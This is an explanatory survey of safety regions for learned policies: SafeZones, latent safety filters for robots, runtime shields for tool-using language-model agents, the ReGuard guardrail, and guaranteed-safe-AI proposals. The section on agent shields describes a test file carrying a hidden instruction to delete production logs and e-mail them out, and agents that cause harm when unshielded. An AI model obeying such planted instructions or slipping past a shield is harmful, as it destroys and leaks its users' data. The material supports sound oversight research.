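A region can also describe what a policy normally does. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, define a SafeZone as a small set of states that contains most of a policy's runs from start to finish. For a set $F$, the escape probability is

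$$\Delta(F) = \Pr(\text{the run visits at least one state outside } F).$$

The problem is to find the smallest $F$ with $\Delta(F) \le \rho$. One intended use is to have a factory robot call an operator only when an assembly leaves its usual states. Another is to place roadside sensors so that most self-driving journeys have coverage all the way.

Choosing the most visited states as the safe region doesn't work, because a run-based measure counts a run as failed if it needs even one state that was left out. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reduced office program that keeps the 90% most popular states but might leave out the one for saving a file.

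They proved that the problem is NP-hard, even for runs of two steps with known transition probabilities. The proof uses a network in which every point has $d$ neighbours and a walker moves to a random neighbour at each step. A clique is a set of points that are all neighbours of one another. A walker that starts in a clique of $k$ points stays inside for two steps with probability $((k-1)/d)^2$, and this probability is lower for any set of $k$ points that isn't a clique. An efficient algorithm for the problem would therefore also find cliques, which is known to be NP-hard.

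Their algorithm finds an approximate answer from sampled runs:

1. Start with $F$ containing only the initial state.
2. Sample a run and count the states in it that are not yet in $F$. If there are $n > 0$ of them, add them all with probability $1/n$.
3. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from new runs. Stop when it is at most $2\rho + \varepsilon$.

Because the algorithm adds a run with probability $1/n$, it is unlikely to add a long, unusual one. At most a share $\rho$ of all runs leave the best possible set. So while the current set's escape probability is above $2\rho$, more than a share $\rho$ of runs leave the current set but stay inside the best one, and these runs still contribute new states. On average, the algorithm therefore adds at least as many states from the best set as from outside it. After enough repetitions, with probability at least 99%, the smallest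 resulting set has an escape probability of at most $2\rho + 2\varepsilon$ and only slightly more than twice as many states as the best set.

In a test on a 30-by-30 grid, 250 of the 900 states were enough to contain over 80% of the runs. When the set was limited to 60 states, choosing the most probable ones produced a disconnected set that contained no complete run, while the new algorithm's set contained some complete runs.

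A SafeZone describes where a policy usually goes, whether or not that is safe. With $\rho = 0.01$, a SafeZone for Shortcut can leave out the forklift lane, because only 1% of runs enter it. A SafeZone for Edge has to include part of the lane, because half of the runs cross the line. The method can therefore detect departures from a policy that people already trust, but it can't show that the policy is safe.

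### Regions in learned representations

A robot with cameras receives millions of pixel values instead of a short list of positions and speeds. A world model is a network that compresses these images into a shorter code, called a latent state, and predicts how the code will change after each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* introduced latent safety filters, which define the unsafe region in terms of this code. People label examples of a failure, such as spilling a bag, and a classifier learns to recognize their codes, so nobody has to write a definition of the failure. The method then solves the usual worst-case safety equation on runs that the world model generates.

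Later work lets users define the safe region when they use the robot. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats a code as a failure if its similarity to the image's code exceeds a calibrated threshold.

The main weakness of all these filters is that two different situations can have the same code. Suppose 950 safe recorded states and 50 unsafe ones share a code. Rejecting the code blocks all 950 safe states, and accepting it lets through all 50 unsafe ones. Better reachability calculations can't help, because the code doesn't distinguish the safe states from the unsafe ones. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a barrier certified on the codes can therefore indicate safety when the physical state is unsafe.

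*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows this with a simulated robot that crosses a hot plate. In ordinary camera images, the robot looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on those images failed to protect it from overheating. When an infrared camera was added, the filter accelerated the robot off the plate in time. The dynamics were simple in both cases, but the first filter's safe region left out heat because the ordinary camera did not measure it.

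World models can also make wrong predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that they can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, which makes the filter overestimate safety and miss even known kinds of failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each predicted code with the one inferred from the next observation. The filter then plans for the worst case within the range of errors this comparison suggests.

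Caution has drawbacks, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how cautious a safety filter must be when it relies on a given latent code. The paper compares three designs. The first adds a safety classifier to a finished world model, the second uses safety labels while training the world model, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

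A filter that worked on many robots would spread the work of collecting labels across them. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter on four simulated two-armed robots at a time and tested it on those four and on a fifth. The filter's input describes each link of the robot's arms and its distance from nearby objects. A planner that ignored an added obstacle controlled the robots in five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The table gives averages over all five choices of the left-out robot.

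| Setting | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, new robot | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter transfers to some new robots but not all. Although it had trained only on six-joint arms, it reduced the collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4% on the one robot with seven joints per arm. On another new robot, the rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Part of the remaining error may come from the discounted safety equation, which Tabbara and colleagues used with a discount factor of 0.9. In the earlier crash example, that factor makes an unavoidable crash look avoidable when it is seven or more steps away, which is at least 0.28 seconds at the filter's rate of 25 decisions per second. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee and that its collision rates remain relatively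 high.

### A tool-using agent described by a few facts

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an e-mail. Its full state is the transcript so far, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, replace the transcript with a few yes/no facts. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write to files, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive command. The last fact is an example of memory added to the state.

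A shield between the agent and its tools permits certain calls for each combination of facts. The aim is to bound the probability of irreversible harm within $T$ calls, whatever language model makes them. The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- Given the facts and the next call, the rest of the transcript has no effect on what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
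- The agent can always halt and hand over to a person, and halting is safe.
- The tools respond in the same way to every agent.
- Engineers know every possible result of each call, though not the probabilities.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. For a call with $k$ possible results and $n$ recorded uses, the true probabilities lie within a total distance

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

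of the recorded frequencies. $R$ is the number of combinations of facts and calls, and the statement holds for all of them at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The analyst has to fix $n$ before seeing the logs. If a combination has fewer than $n$ uses, the method allows any probabilities for it.

Robust value iteration then computes the worst case. Let $D(s)$ be the permitted calls and $C(s,a)$ the set of probabilities that fit the logs. The bound $\bar V_k(s)$ on the risk within $k$ calls is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after halting. In all other states, it starts at $\bar V_0(s) = 0$ and follows

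$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

The first maximum covers every possible agent, and the second covers every environment that fits the logs. For example, suppose a call with two possible results misfired in 12% of 4,000 recorded uses. With $R = 96$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the calculation assumes a misfire rate of up to 15.2%. If the bound exceeds the risk budget, the method removes permissions one at a time until the bound is within the budget.

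The shield assigns the worst result that engineers consider possible to any call that never appears in the logs, so it blocks a dangerous call even if nobody has ever made it. In the file-system test, the logs came from a careful agent that never took a harmful route. A shield that treated the recorded frequencies as exact reported zero risk, but an adversarial agent did harm with probability 1. The robust shield prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations. Forbidding every combination with fewer than ten recorded uses was also safe, but ruled out 80.2% of them.

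Baheri and Wei then ran seven controllers behind the same shield. One was a scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran for 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and e-mail them out. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of each controller's episodes were unsafe. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so the average rate is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence.

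The shield did not always reduce performance. At the less random setting, the largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the shield. The middle-sized model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield because, after a call was blocked, it got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed the task at this setting.

These are small models in a simple sandbox that the researchers built themselves. The theorem also applies to much more capable agents, but they are more likely to find a route to harm that the facts do not describe.

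To test the effect of a missing fact, Baheri and Wei deleted the one about confirmation. In four of the seven combinations with enough data, the next state then depended detectably on the previous one, so the first assumption was false. They also proved that if the rest of the transcript can shift the probabilities by a total of at most $\eta$, the risk bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. After the deletion, the largest shift they measured was 0.18 using only the previous state, and 0.63 using the previous action as well. Over ten calls, even a shift of 0.18 would add 0.9 to the bound and make it almost useless.

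The test can reveal a missing fact but can't prove that none is missing. Looking further back quickly reduces the number of combinations with enough data to test. On a separate grid problem, 160 combinations had enough data when the test considered only the previous state, but none did when it also considered the previous action. If the list of unsafe states omits a harm, such as reading private files, the certificate does not cover that harm, however good the logs are.

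### Learning when an agent can still recover

Halting is not always safe, because an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a guardrail that predicts failure and takes over with a safer action.

The guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates the worst future safety margin after each possible action. The margin measures an outcome in a simulator, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than the wording of the agent's output. Training uses the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is negative, ReGuard substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

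In the first test, each model had to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only text.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that knew the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same approach, but with a language model judging single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes many steps ahead clearly helped, but the monitor overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail.

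ReGuard raised the success rates of other language models when it supervised their driving. A guardrail that could only stop the car had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended at each stop, and it did not help the models reach their destination.

In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver and reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, but its prompt already contained the correct action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could identify the safe action.

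Pandya and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator with reliable signals of harm, which many uses of language models lack. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply similar mathematics to ordinary text generation, where no simulator shows what a reader will do with an answer. They treat each new word as a step through the model's internal states. A text is in the unsafe region if a classifier trained on tweets rates it at least 50% likely to be offensive. Politely worded dangerous instructions could fall outside this region. They use the same classifier to measure safety after steering, so their results can't reveal such omissions.

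### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes specifying acceptable states of the outside world for advanced AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

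In 2025 and 2026, researchers built comparable combinations for small, closed systems. Baheri and Wei's method has all three parts, with the log-based probabilities as the world model, the list of unsafe states as the specification, and robust value iteration as the verifier. Tools in the 2026 verification competition proved that small neural-network controllers meet their goals. Both are far from modeling a hospital or a city.

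Critics object that nobody can write the world model or the region well enough. A proof covers only the causes of harm that the model includes, and a capable system may cause harm in ways its designers did not consider. Many harms also lack an exact definition. If engineers struggle to define a spilled bag, they will find it harder to define manipulation or an unfair decision. Learning the region from examples avoids writing it down, but a learned region can omit the quantity that matters, as in the hot plate example.

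Supporters reply that a useful specification can cover just one task and a few severe harms, such as a power grid failure, rather than everything people value. The world model can include a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then holds for all of them. People can also inspect and correct a written model and specification, which they can't do with the inside of a large neural network.

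This reply is convincing for a system that acts through a narrow interface, where engineers can list each action's possible results and stopping is safe. Wider ranges make the true world less likely to lie outside the model, but they leave fewer useful actions that a verifier can prove safe. For a system that advises millions of people or writes software for others to run, no one has yet produced a list of possible results that a proof could start from.
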